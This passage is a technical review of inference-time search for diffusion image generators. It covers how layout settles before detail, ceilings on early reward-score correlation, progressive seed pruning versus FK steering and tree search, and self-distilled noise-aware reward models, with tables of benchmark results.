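Generators form the large shapes of an image first and the fine detail last. Savani and colleagues explain the order with a short calculation. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low spatial frequencies for broad shapes and high ones for fine detail. In natural images the power at frequency $k$ falls roughly as $|k|^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, while the noise has equal power at every frequency. At noise level $t$, the ratio of signal to noise is therefore

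$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha = 2$, a frequency eight times as high as another has 1/64 of the power. If the lower frequency reaches a certain signal-to-noise ratio at noise level 0.9, the higher one reaches it only at about 0.53. Between these two levels, the broad pattern is visible but noise still hides the fine one.

Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, measured this order in large generators. They split the latents of 50-step runs into five frequency bands and subtracted each prompt's average over seeds, which leaves what is specific to each seed. In each band, they then measured the cosine between the clean estimate and the finished image. The cosine is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the noise level at which it reaches 0.5, and higher values mean the band settles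 earlier.

| Cycles per image | Flux | Qwen-Image | SD3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.987 | 0.958 | above 0.99 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| Above 32 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.850 |

In one Flux example, a woman's pose and hat are in place at a noise level of about 0.97, and an orb in her hand appears by about 0.9. Later steps add detail without changing the composition.

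The spacing between the bands also fits the theory. If one band's variance between seeds is $V$ times another's, it should settle at a noise level $t$ with odds $t/(1-t)$ that are $\sqrt{V}$ times as high. The coarse bands have 100 to 1,000 times the variance of the finest. On Flux, the finest band settles at 0.860, or odds of about 6.1. A hundredfold difference in variance multiplies those odds by ten, which predicts a noise level of 0.984 for the coarse bands. The measured value for the coarsest is 0.987. Across 146 such measurements, the odds rose as variance to the power 0.44, slightly below the predicted 0.5.

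The coarse part of the starting noise fixes the image's layout. Duan and colleagues separated the noise into a coarse part, mostly by averaging two-by-two blocks of values, and the fine remainder. When they redrew only the fine part, the early estimates of the clean image still resembled those of the original run, with a cosine between 0.86 and 0.98 on four generators. When they redrew only the coarse part, the cosine was within 0.04 of zero.

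How well a reward model can rank unfinished images depends largely on how much of the reward depends on the layout. Flux's default four-step schedule crosses all noise levels above 0.9 in its first step, so a longer default run reaches 0.9 about a quarter of the way through. In the TTSnap measurements, tau for ImageReward was still only 0.27 at that stage. The two experiments used different settings, so the match in timing is rough, but it suggests that a reward model still ranks candidates poorly even well after most of the layout has settled. This is probably partly because much of the difference in final reward comes from later detail, and partly because the reward model can't judge a layout from a blurred picture.

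Another experiment by Duan and colleagues supports a role for both layout and detail. They took four Flux seeds, made a quick sample from each using about as much computation as three full steps, and picked a seed by the quick samples' ImageReward scores. They then compared the result with that of picking from the finished 50-step images.

| How the quick sample is made | Share of the possible gain |
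|---|---|
| Default schedule with three steps | 2% |
| Schedule tuned for three steps | 20% |
| Decide-then-Render | 32% |

Decide-then-Render, the paper's proposed method, spends several low-resolution steps on the noise levels where the layout forms and then finishes at full resolution. Its samples are the closest of the three to the 50-step images and also lead to the best seed choices. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the samples are better in general. On the paper's main test prompts, their average ImageReward score was 0.63, compared with 0.20 for the tuned schedule and −1.08 for the default one. Even with a largely faithful layout, seed selection misses two thirds of the possible gain. The samples are also complete images from a shortened run, so the percentages don't carry over to clean estimates.

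#### How scores change from step to step

Savani and colleagues measured the absolute change in the expected image's PickScore at each denoising step on 256 GenEval prompts. The changes were largest in the early steps and shrank towards the end. They conclude that most of the improvement in reward comes from decisions about composition.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurement, because the average counts rises and falls alike and the expected image is also becoming clearer. Some of the early change may come from the image becoming clear enough for PickScore to judge. The figures do show that scores change a lot early and little late. Large changes can reorder candidates whose scores are far apart, while small ones mostly reorder candidates that are already close. This fits the previous section's observation that the eventual best candidate survives pruning more often than the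 share of inverted pairs would suggest.

In one pair of runs for the same prompt, the two PickScore curves cross several times. One dips at noise level 0.86 and recovers, the other drops sharply at 0.71, and both end at about 0.90. A search that pruned during either dip would have discarded a candidate about as good as the one it kept. This is only one example, and the sampler is stochastic, so fresh noise may have caused some of the movement.

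#### Guidance delays the layout

Text-to-image generators usually run with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step, the network predicts a velocity with the prompt, $v_c$, and one without it, $v_u$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_c + (g-1)(v_c - v_u).$$

The guidance scale $g$ is typically well above 1. Flux imitates the effect of this formula with a single prediction. Duan and colleagues found that guidance makes the layout settle later. Guidance lowered the agreement, measured after the first step, between the coarsest band of the clean estimate and that of the finished image from 0.86 to 0.63 on Flux, from 0.79 to 0.35 on Qwen-Image, and from 0.86 to 0.49 on SD3.5 Large. The delay grew with the guidance scale.

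Without guidance, the clean estimate is roughly the average of the images that are still possible. Guidance pushes the estimate past that average in the direction of the prompt, and the result may not resemble any of those images. Stronger guidance could therefore also make early rankings less reliable, but Duan and colleagues compared images rather than rewards and did not test this.

### What a stochastic sampler has yet to decide

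The errors described so far come from how the search evaluates a candidate's current state. With a stochastic sampler, part of the final reward also depends on noise the sampler has not drawn yet, and no early score can predict that part.

The limit follows from a short derivation. Within one prompt, split the final reward into the value function and a remainder:

$$r = V(x_t) + u, \qquad V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t], \qquad \mathbb{E}[u \mid x_t] = 0.$$

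Let $s$ be any early score computed from the state $x_t$. The remainder averages zero for every state, so it is uncorrelated with $s$, and $\operatorname{Cov}(s, r) = \operatorname{Cov}(s, V)$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{Corr}(s, r) = \operatorname{Corr}(s, V)\,\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t])}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}}.$$

The correlation on the right measures how well the score reflects the state. It can't exceed 1, so the square root is an upper limit on the correlation between any early score and the final reward. This limit depends only on the share of the variance in reward that the state already determines. If scores and rewards are normally distributed, the limit also sets a minimum for the share of inverted pairs.

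| Share of reward variance settled | Highest possible correlation | Fewest pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 10% |

In the world with only two images, −1 and +1, the ceiling rises during generation. The reward is now $x$ itself, so +1 is the better ending. A stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process takes a latent of 0.5 at noise level 0.9 to +1 with a probability of only 53%. Over all latents, the ceiling rises from about 0.11 at that noise level to about 0.74 at noise level 0.5.

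A deterministic sampler takes every positive latent to +1 and every negative one to −1, so the sign of the latent predicts the final reward perfectly at any noise level. In general, if the sampler is deterministic, $V(x_t)$ equals the final reward, so the square root equals 1 and there is no ceiling in principle. Almost a third of pairs on Flux are in the wrong order after step 6 of 20, and if the sampler is deterministic, all of those errors come from predicting the final reward incorrectly from the latent.

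In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast between stochastic and deterministic sampling when they train a four-step generator. The natural measure of how good an intermediate state was is its expected final reward, which they estimate from the reward of the one image produced. This estimate can be far off with a stochastic sampler but is exact with a deterministic one. In their experiments, training with deterministic paths converged faster and gave better final results than training with stochastic paths. They suggest the same explanation for the success of MixGRPO, an earlier method that makes some of the sampler's steps deterministic.

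A search could also use a sampler that adds fresh noise only before a checkpoint and runs deterministically afterwards. The state at the checkpoint then fixes the final image, so the ceiling there is 1. For a sampler that stays stochastic, researchers could estimate the ceiling by finishing each of many states several times and comparing the variance between states with the total variance. This takes a lot of computation, but it would show the most a better early score could gain before anyone trains one.

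Stochastic sampling can also make the images harder to judge. Savani and colleagues found that a common stochastic sampler for flow-matching models leaves visible noise in the images. They calculate that it adds more variance at each step than the noise level requires, and that the excess builds up. They argue that this weakens the reward signal because the reward models learned from clean images. A modified sampler gave cleaner images and faster training.

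### Which errors could training remove?

The obvious remedy is to train a reward model on unfinished candidates, with the final reward as the target. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* notes that if the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the expected final reward given the input. A network that learned this prediction would have no Jensen gap, because it would not score an average image as if it were an outcome. In the first example, it would give candidate A a score of 1. It would also stop misjudging blurry images, because it would learn to discount strong edges at step 6 if they don't correlate with high final rewards.

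The late arrival of detail is harder to deal with. With a deterministic sampler, the latent already determines the final texture, but computing it normally requires running a very large network for all the remaining steps. A reward model has to predict the result in one pass with far less computation. It can learn regularities, such as that a certain kind of layout usually ends with well-formed hands, but it is unlikely to reproduce the whole calculation. More data and larger networks could reduce the resulting error and could, in principle, eliminate it.

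How well the network can judge an unfinished image depends partly on its input, which is the decoded clean estimate in some methods and the noisy latent in others. Two latents can have almost identical clean estimates but end in different images. In the world of two images, latents of 0.5 and −0.5 at noise level 0.9 have estimates of 0.06 and −0.06, yet they end at opposite extremes. The difference between those estimates may be too faint to use in a decoded picture.

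How the training examples are made also matters. One way is to add noise to finished images. A given latent could then have come from many images, and the best prediction is the average of their rewards. With the reward $x$, this average is 0.06 for the latent of 0.5, although a deterministic sampler would take that latent to +1. The other way is to record the generator's own deterministic runs, which pair each latent with the image it leads to, so the best prediction is that image's reward. For a stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process, the two kinds of data have the same ideal prediction in theory.

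Training can't teach a network to predict noise that a stochastic sampler has yet to draw. Even a perfect network can't exceed the ceiling that this noise sets, and the only ways to raise it are to prune later or to add less fresh noise after the checkpoint. Training also doesn't correct flaws in the final reward. A network that learned to predict HPS v2.1's final scores would also overrate glossy pictures, and would do so earlier in generation.

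## When does early pruning pay with an unmodified reward model?

Pruning gives a search more candidates to choose from but a less reliable way of choosing. A simple model shows when this trade pays. Suppose that within one prompt the early score $s$ and the final reward $r$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. A candidate with early score $s$ then has an expected final reward of $\rho s$. Write $m_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal draws. If the search keeps only the candidate with the highest of $N$ early scores, its expected final reward is

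$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \rho\, m_N.$$

Suppose a search runs eight seeds halfway, scores them and finishes only the best. This uses the compute of $8 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 4.5$ full runs and gains $1.42\rho$. Best-of-4 gains 1.03, so pruning is better if $\rho$ is above about 0.72. This comparison slightly favours pruning because it uses half a run more. With seven seeds, both methods use four full runs, and $\rho$ has to exceed 0.76 for pruning to be better.

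Finishing several survivors makes the search less sensitive to errors in the early score. That score only has to keep a good candidate in the pool, because the search then picks among the finished candidates by final reward. All the plans below use as much compute as four full runs, not counting decoding and scoring.

| Seeds scored halfway | Seeds finished | Gain if early scores are useless | Gain if they are perfect | $\rho$ needed to match best-of-4 |
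|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

For normally distributed scores, Kendall's tau converts to a correlation by $\rho = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$. Converted this way, the ImageReward measurements on Flux in the TTSnap version of the paper by Yu and colleagues give a $\rho$ of about 0.83 halfway through generation and 0.41 after a quarter. Even pruning to a single seed should therefore be worthwhile at the halfway point, but not after a quarter. At the quarter point, the compute for four full runs is enough to score 13 seeds and finish one, but the expected gain is only 0.69. Keeping three of seven seeds there uses the same compute and gains about 1.14, so early pruning can be worthwhile if it is mild.

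Real scores differ from those the model assumes. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the range of ImageReward as −2 to 2, so extra seeds add less than $m_N$ implies on an easy prompt, where most images score near the top. The correlation must also be measured within a single prompt. The correlations that Guimarães and Perona plot don't qualify because they pool all prompts and seeds, according to their supplement.

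### Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona's Progressive Seed Pruning is the most thorough test of pruning with an unmodified reward model. By default, it cuts eight seeds to four at 25% of the way through generation and to two at 50%, using the same amount of denoising compute as best-of-4. The main experiments use ImageReward for both the cuts and the final choice.

The tests used the 553 GenEval prompts and deterministic samplers. The ImageReward and GenEval figures below are averages over three runs. The human figures are the share of images, one per prompt, that annotators judged to match the prompt.

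| Generator | Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | Single image | −0.159 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| SD v1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| SD v1.5 | Pruning | 0.827 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| SDXL | Single image | 0.431 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| SDXL | Pruning | 1.224 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Single image | 1.045 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
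| SD 3.5 Large | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Pruning | 1.380 | 0.747 | 0.841 |

Pruning reaches a higher ImageReward score than best-of-4 on all three generators. Its lead on GenEval shrinks as the generator gets better and disappears on SD 3.5. Guimarães and Perona found that once ImageReward is already high, raising it further improves GenEval accuracy only slightly.

The decoding and scoring add some time. On SDXL, pruning took 13.7 seconds, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4 and 23.9 for best-of-8. On SD v1.5, the corresponding times were 3.0, 2.7 and 4.7 seconds. If best-of-N on SDXL also had the extra 10% of time, it would gain an estimated 0.03 ImageReward points under the normal model, much less than pruning's lead of 0.126. Memory is a bigger drawback on SDXL. Pruning's peak use was 13.3 GiB, compared with 10.8 GiB for best-of-8, because SDXL's decoder is large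 relative to the rest of the model.

The paper also measures regret, the difference in final reward between the best candidate before a cut and the best one after it. Average regret at each of the two cuts is close to 0.01 ImageReward points on SDXL and SD 3.5, and larger on SD v1.5. The eventual winner survives the first cut about 80% of the time, so when the cut drops it, the best remaining candidate is only about 0.05 points worse on average.

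Regret over the whole search also falls as the budget grows. Guimarães and Perona scaled the schedule up to a budget of 16 full runs, where it starts with 32 seeds, and compared it with finishing every seed in the same pool. The gap narrowed at each larger budget. One would expect this if rankings are noisy but informative, since a larger pool usually contains several candidates almost as good as the best, and pruning would have to remove all of them to cause a large loss.

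#### Do people prefer the results?

Human scores are higher with pruning on all three generators, but the margins over best-of-4 are small for a study of this size. On SDXL, annotators accepted about 17 more of the 553 images with pruning. If the two sets of images were independent, the 95% intervals for the difference would be 3.1 ± 5.4 percentage points on SDXL, 3.0 ± 5.7 on SD v1.5, and 1.0 ± 4.4 on SD 3.5. Averaging the three differences would give 2.4 ± 3.0 points, an interval that still includes zero.

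Both methods used the same prompts, so a paired comparison could be more precise. The SDXL difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the two methods received different verdicts on fewer than about 14% of the prompts. The paper doesn't report this share. All three annotators agreed on 80.3% of the images, so the verdicts are fairly noisy.

The advantage over a single image is much clearer. People accepted the images that pruning selected more often than the generator's ordinary output, by 19 points on SD v1.5, 18 on SDXL and 5 on SD 3.5. They probably also accept them more often than best-of-4's images, since the GenEval and ImageReward results mostly favor pruning too, but the human study alone doesn't establish this.

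#### The schedule matters less than one might expect

With a deterministic sampler, the pruning schedule does not change the output each seed would produce if run to completion. Guimarães and Perona could therefore generate 32 complete candidates per prompt, store their scores at every step, and replay thousands of pruning decisions without running the generator again. They searched over schedules with up to four cuts and a budget of at most four full runs. For SD 3.5, storing the scores for 100 prompts took 39 hours on an H200 GPU, and the search took 40 minutes without a GPU.

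They then tested the best schedules on the GenEval prompts, which the search had not used, and found little or no improvement over the default. The selected schedules nevertheless look quite different from one another:

| Generator | Total steps | Starting seeds | Cut after steps | Seeds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 64 | 8 | 20, 36, 56 | 3, 2, 1 |
| SDXL | 64 | 16 | 4, 8, 24, 40 | 8, 4, 3, 2 |
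| SD 3.5 Large | 32 | 8 | 8, 12, 22, 30 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The SDXL schedule halves the pool after only 4 of 64 steps, when the ranking is probably close to random. Even a random cut does little harm at that point. It wastes 32 of the 256 steps in the budget, four for each of the eight dropped seeds, and leaves eight random seeds, as many as the default starts with. Mistakes do more harm later, when fewer candidates remain and the search has used more steps on each.

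Pruning also beat best-of-4 when Guimarães and Perona held the noise fixed and searched over rewordings of the prompt. The GenEval scores were 0.533 to 0.512 on SD v1.5 and 0.604 to 0.598 on SDXL. Pruning also won on versions of the generators that other researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences, by 0.593 to 0.562 and 0.667 to 0.657.

### Results from other groups

Two groups have since run Progressive Seed Pruning, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate four images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts. Pruning guided by ImageReward scored 0.75, the same as best-of-4, with 5% fewer denoising steps.

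They also tried a slightly earlier schedule, with cuts at 20% and 40%, which uses 10% less denoising than best-of-4. The rows of this table differ only in the scoring model.

| Scored by | Best-of-4 | Pruning from 8 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| VQAScore | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.780 |
| Keystone | 0.791 | 0.819 | 0.820 |

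VQAScore is the probability that a multimodal model answers yes when asked whether the image matches the prompt. Keystone, the score Fan and colleagues propose, uses a multimodal model to answer a separate question about each object, count, colour and position in the prompt. None of the four was trained on unfinished images.

Keystone comes closest to the ideal. Pruning with it matches best-of-8 with less than half the denoising compute and beats best-of-4 by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.6. It also judges early estimates best. About half of HPS v2.1's gain over best-of-4 comes from prompts about counts, one of the few things it can judge at step 8. Oddly, pruning with HPS v2.1 also scores higher than finishing all eight candidates and using HPS v2.1 to choose among them. The early scores may add information about layout that its final score misses, but the paper gives no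 interval for this difference, and it could be chance.

The comparison counts only the generator's work. Keystone also needs 14 calls to an outside model per image, which cost about a tenth of a cent in total and took a median of 8.4 seconds each. The calls for one checkpoint run in parallel, but pruning has to wait for three rounds of them, which would add at least about 25 seconds per image. ImageReward and HPS v2.1 run on the same machine as the generator and take a small fraction of that time.

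Early scores can also save compute by helping to decide when to stop searching. Fan and colleagues tested a search that scores one candidate partway through denoising and finishes it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the search starts several more and finishes only the one with the best early score. With ImageReward, this reached the same GenEval score as best-of-2 (0.725 against 0.724) with a third less denoising. An unmodified reward model may therefore help to decide which prompts need more search, even if it can't improve results at a fixed budget.

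The other rerun is more favourable to pruning. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL. They tested both methods on GenEval, RareBench (unusual objects and combinations) and T2I-CompBench++ (attributes, spatial relations and counts). ImageReward guided both methods, and other models scored the results. Pruning did better on 11 of the 12 main scores, and on SDXL it raised GenEval from 63.0 to 65.2 out of 100. It did worse only on GenEval with SD v1.4, by 0.1. Many of the gains are only a point or two, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, but the direction is consistent. The sampler was stochastic throughout, so pruning doesn't depend on a deterministic one.

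### Copying the promising candidates

Pruning leaves the memory and compute of the dropped candidates free for other uses. Many search methods instead fill each vacant place with a copy of a better candidate. The best known is FK steering, named after the Feynman–Kac formulas in probability theory, which Singhal and colleagues introduced. Its aim is to sample from the generator's own distribution, reweighted towards high rewards:

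$$p_{\text{target}}(x_0) \propto p(x_0)\, e^{\lambda r(x_0)}.$$

The method denoises several candidates in parallel, four in the main experiments. At fixed checkpoints it does the following.

1. Score the clean estimate of each candidate with the reward model.
2. Give each candidate a weight of $e^{\lambda b}$, where $b$ is the highest score it has had so far.
3. Draw four candidates with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some candidates get several copies and others disappear.
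4. Continue denoising the copies with separate noise.

Singhal and colleagues use this variant for images, though they also describe weights based on the change in score since the last checkpoint or on the sum of all scores so far. They set $\lambda$ to 10, so a candidate that leads another by half an ImageReward point gets $e^5$, or about 150, times its weight. Early ImageReward scores are often off by half a point, so a single overestimated candidate can take over the whole population. Because the weights use the highest score so far, a candidate also keeps the credit for an inflated early score after its later scores fall.

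FK steering needs a stochastic sampler, since the copies would otherwise all end in the same image. The standard stochastic sampler gave poor results for SD 3.5, so Guimarães and Perona built one with adjustable noise and chose the largest amount that didn't lower the final reward. At each step it adds noise with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the current noise level, which may be too little for the copies to diverge enough.

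In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, FK steering with four candidates beat best-of-4 on GenEval for all four Stable Diffusion models, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. In later GenEval comparisons by other groups, FK steering scored below best-of-4 all six times: on three generators tested by Guimarães and Perona, two tested by Gourabathina and colleagues, and one tested by Fan and colleagues, where it scored 0.709 against 0.751. Some gaps were as small as 0.2 percentage points, but the same result in all six comparisons is hard to attribute to chance. FK steering's need for a stochastic sampler can't explain all of the gaps, because Gourabathina and colleagues used the same stochastic sampler for both methods.

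A more likely explanation is that copying candidates based on early scores is riskier than pruning them. FK steering starts with four seeds and can lose some but never add new ones, while pruning starts with eight for the same compute. If the layout is mostly settled by the first checkpoint, copies of one candidate share its layout and its mistakes, so the search explores variations in detail rather than different layouts.

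#### Searching the denoising process as a tree

If a sampler adds noise at every step, each draw of noise leads to a different next state, so the possible runs form a tree. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts two standard tree-search methods.

Their breadth-first search advances all candidates together and gives each a number of continuations proportional to its score, rounded to a whole number. It therefore closely resembles FK steering, but with less randomness in the copying. For deterministic samplers, they cap the number of continuations at one, which turns the method into pruning. In a test that steered an unconditional generator towards particular ImageNet categories, pruning was more effective at small budgets and copying at larger ones.

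The paper's depth-first search follows one candidate until its score falls below a threshold, then adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again. It needed up to half as much compute as best-of-N for the same score on T2I-CompBench, and it used more compute on difficult prompts without needing difficulty labels. But the same models that guided the search also score the results in the benchmark, so the experiment shows that early scores can help find images with high final scores, but not whether those images are better.

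Other methods avoid relying on a single early score. Monte Carlo tree search finishes many runs and uses their rewards to decide which branches to explore, but Ramesh and Mardani found it impractical because the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps. They instead scored the clean estimate after each step and greedily picked the noise that gave the highest-scoring estimate. In the comparison by Guimarães and Perona, this greedy method did worse than best-of-4 on all three generators, even when scored by ImageReward. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* keeps the finished runs and passes their rewards back up the tree, but it is harder to run in parallel because its steps depend on one another.

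A compromise is to take a few coarse denoising steps from each candidate and score the resulting image instead of the clean estimate. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) does this for video. TRAILMIX, a method by Gourabathina and colleagues, does it for images and also adjusts how strongly the scores affect the copying. With four candidates on SDXL, TRAILMIX scored 69.4 on GenEval, compared with 65.2 for pruning and 61.4 for FK steering. It used 16% more denoising than those two methods, but 42% less than best-of-8, which scored 69.2. The result suggests that copying can work with better early scores, but the main comparison changes both the scores and the copying, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

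### Higher reward without better images

In Guimarães and Perona's tests on SDXL, breadth-first search scored higher than pruning on ImageReward (1.247 to 1.224) but lower on GenEval (0.636 to 0.645). They say this supports their argument that choosing among seeds is less prone to reward hacking.

There is good theoretical reason to expect this. Pruning with a deterministic sampler returns one of eight images the generator would have made anyway, so no image can become more than eight times as likely as under ordinary sampling, however much the reward model overrates it. Copying has a much looser limit, because selection at each checkpoint can favour the same overrated features again.

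The breadth-first result is weak evidence for it. The GenEval gap is 0.9 percentage points. With 553 prompts and three runs, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1.7 points if the images were independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. No annotators judged the breadth-first images. Breadth-first search also used a stochastic sampler while pruning used a deterministic one, and that difference alone could affect image quality. On SD v1.5, pruning led on both measures, so there was no conflict to explain.

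DSearch, the tree search that beat best-of-4 on ImageReward but not with annotators, provides stronger evidence. It also used a stochastic sampler, but in the human study it trailed best-of-4 by eight points on SD v1.5, well beyond the sampling error.

One remedy is to use two reward models that make different mistakes. In ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier's gradient to guide images towards a category during generation, then selected the best of several. When the same classifier guided and selected among eight candidates, a separate classifier recognised the right category in 35.8% of the results. This rose to 49.2% when a second classifier did the selecting. Gradient guidance is more prone to reward hacking than pruning is, so a second model would probably help pruning less.

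### Goals that depend on late detail

Guimarães and Perona expect pruning to gain less when the goal, such as aesthetic quality, depends on fine detail that appears late in generation. Early scores then depend less on the seed, and a larger pool of seeds helps less if the search can't tell which ones will produce good images. They point to SDXL, where images selected by pruning scored lower on HPS than those from several other search methods.

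*x-Prediction Is All You Need* (2026) supports the premise. It stops generators early and uses the clean estimate as the finished image. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scores for image content approached their full-run values earlier than scores for visual quality. However, these are average scores, which can level off while the ranking of the candidates is still changing.

The results with HPS don't clearly show the expected weakness. ImageReward guided the search in the SDXL comparison, so that comparison provides little evidence about how well HPS could prune. Guimarães and Perona also ran the search with HPS as the guide. One way to compare the two reward models is to measure how much pruning adds to best-of-4's improvement over a single image, as scored by the same reward model that guides the search.

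| Generator | Added by pruning, ImageReward | Added by pruning, HPS |
|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 21% | 24% |
| SDXL | 19% | 26% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 15% | 27% |

By this measure, pruning helps at least as much with HPS. The HPS differences are only a few thousandths of a point, so rounding alone could move these percentages by several points. HPS also rewards a good match with the prompt as well as good looks, so a purely aesthetic reward would be a better test. If its early scores were uninformative, the table of plans at the start of this section suggests starting with fewer seeds, pruning later and finishing more of them.

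## Does self-distillation on unfinished images repair the ranking?

Self-distillation trains a copy of a reward model to predict, from an unfinished image, the score that the original model will give the finished one. Yu and colleagues call their form of it noise-aware reward finetuning (NARF). In the TTSnap version of their paper, after step 5 of 20, NARF lowers the share of pairs that ImageReward puts in the wrong order from 36% to 27%. This only partly repairs the ranking, and the evidence for better images is weaker than the evidence for better rankings.

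### Learning the final score from an early picture

The training data come from the generator itself.

1. Take a list of prompts and generate several images for each, using the same deterministic sampler as the search.
2. At each denoising step where a search might prune, decode the clean estimate and store it.
3. Score the finished image with the original reward model.
4. Give that one score, as a label, to every estimate stored during the run.
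5. Fine-tune a copy of the reward model to predict the label from the estimate and the prompt.

The method needs only prompts and computing time, with no human judgments of images. The copy is also trained on real intermediate states from the same generator, which are the kind of picture it will score in a search.

The loss is the squared error between prediction and label. Write $z$ for everything the copy receives (the decoded estimate, the prompt and the checkpoint), $f(z)$ for its prediction and $r$ for the final reward. For any fixed $z$,

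$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-r)^2 \mid z\big] = \big(f(z)-\mathbb{E}[r \mid z]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(r \mid z).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss is lowest when $f(z) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z]$, the expected final reward given the input. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* proves the same for noisy latents. Before NARF, *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) proposed learning the final reward by regression as an alternative to scoring the clean estimate. NARF adds a convenient starting point, since a copy of ImageReward encodes a lot about pictures and prompts before fine-tuning.

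With a deterministic sampler, the variance term comes only from runs that look alike when decoded but finish with different rewards. The copy predicts the average of those rewards for every such run.

If a search keeps several candidates, ranking them by average reward can discard one worth keeping. Suppose candidate A will score 1.0, B will score 0.9, and C will score either 0 or 1.6 with equal probability. C has the lowest expected reward, 0.8. But a search that keeps two of the three should keep A and C, because the better of those two averages 1.3, whereas the better of A and B is always 1.0. The soft value function, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r} \mid z]$, gives more weight to good endings and would rank C first, at 1.09. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* considers this target but uses the plain average because training was more stable. NARF is trained with squared error, so it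 also targets the plain average.

### How much better the ranking gets

For the TTSnap version, Yu and colleagues generated eight images for each of 5,000 prompts, then trained for two hours on four A100 GPUs. By the compute figures given earlier for Flux, generating the 40,000 training images takes as much computation as 2,000 searches that finish 20 images each, so the method makes sense for a service that runs many searches. They trained only on steps 1 to 15 of 20 because fine-tuning barely helps on later steps and pruning there saves little compute.

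The table compares the original ImageReward with the fine-tuned copy, which was trained on nearly clean estimates first and very noisy ones last. The final column, interpolated from the paper's per-step figures, gives the step at which the original reaches the fine-tuned copy's tau.

| After step (of 20) | Tau, original | Tau, NARF | Original matches NARF at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.062 | 2.5 |
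| 3 | 0.099 | 0.251 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.271 | 0.464 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.544 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.513 | 0.629 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 0.709 | 0.742 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 15.0 |

Around the steps where a search would usually prune, NARF ranks candidates about as well as the original reward model does two denoising steps later, which saves roughly 20 TFLOPs per candidate. The fine-tuned copy is the same size as the original, so scoring takes no more compute. Rankings after the first step are still almost useless, and by step 15 fine-tuning no longer improves them. In between, the fine-tuned model still makes many mistakes. After step 6, it puts 23% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 32% for the original.

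The DOG-Trim version provides a rough check on how much data self-distillation needs. It again uses 5,000 prompts but only four images for each, half as many in total. Its ranking figures come from an unnamed reward model and 35-step runs, so the table compares the two versions by the share of denoising completed.

| Denoising completed | TTSnap, 40,000 images | DOG-Trim, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|
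| 20% | 0.168 → 0.330 | 0.258 → 0.410 |
| 40% | 0.513 → 0.629 | 0.521 → 0.645 |
| 60% | 0.709 → 0.742 | 0.693 → 0.736 |

Tau improves by nearly the same amount in both experiments. They differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data, but nothing here suggests that 20,000 images are too few. If 20,000 are enough, generating many more would not fix most of the remaining errors.

Fine-tuning also raises pruning recall after step 7 in the DOG-Trim version, from 0.712 to 0.812. Chance is 0.5 on this measure, so the fine-tuned model is about 62% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 42% for the original.

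#### Squared error against a pairwise loss

A search uses only the order of the scores, so a loss that trains the order directly might do better. The obvious choice is ImageReward's own pairwise (Bradley–Terry) loss, which ignores how far apart the two final rewards are. Yu and colleagues compared the two losses in the TTSnap version.

| After step | Original | Pairwise loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
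| 1 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.144 | 0.130 |
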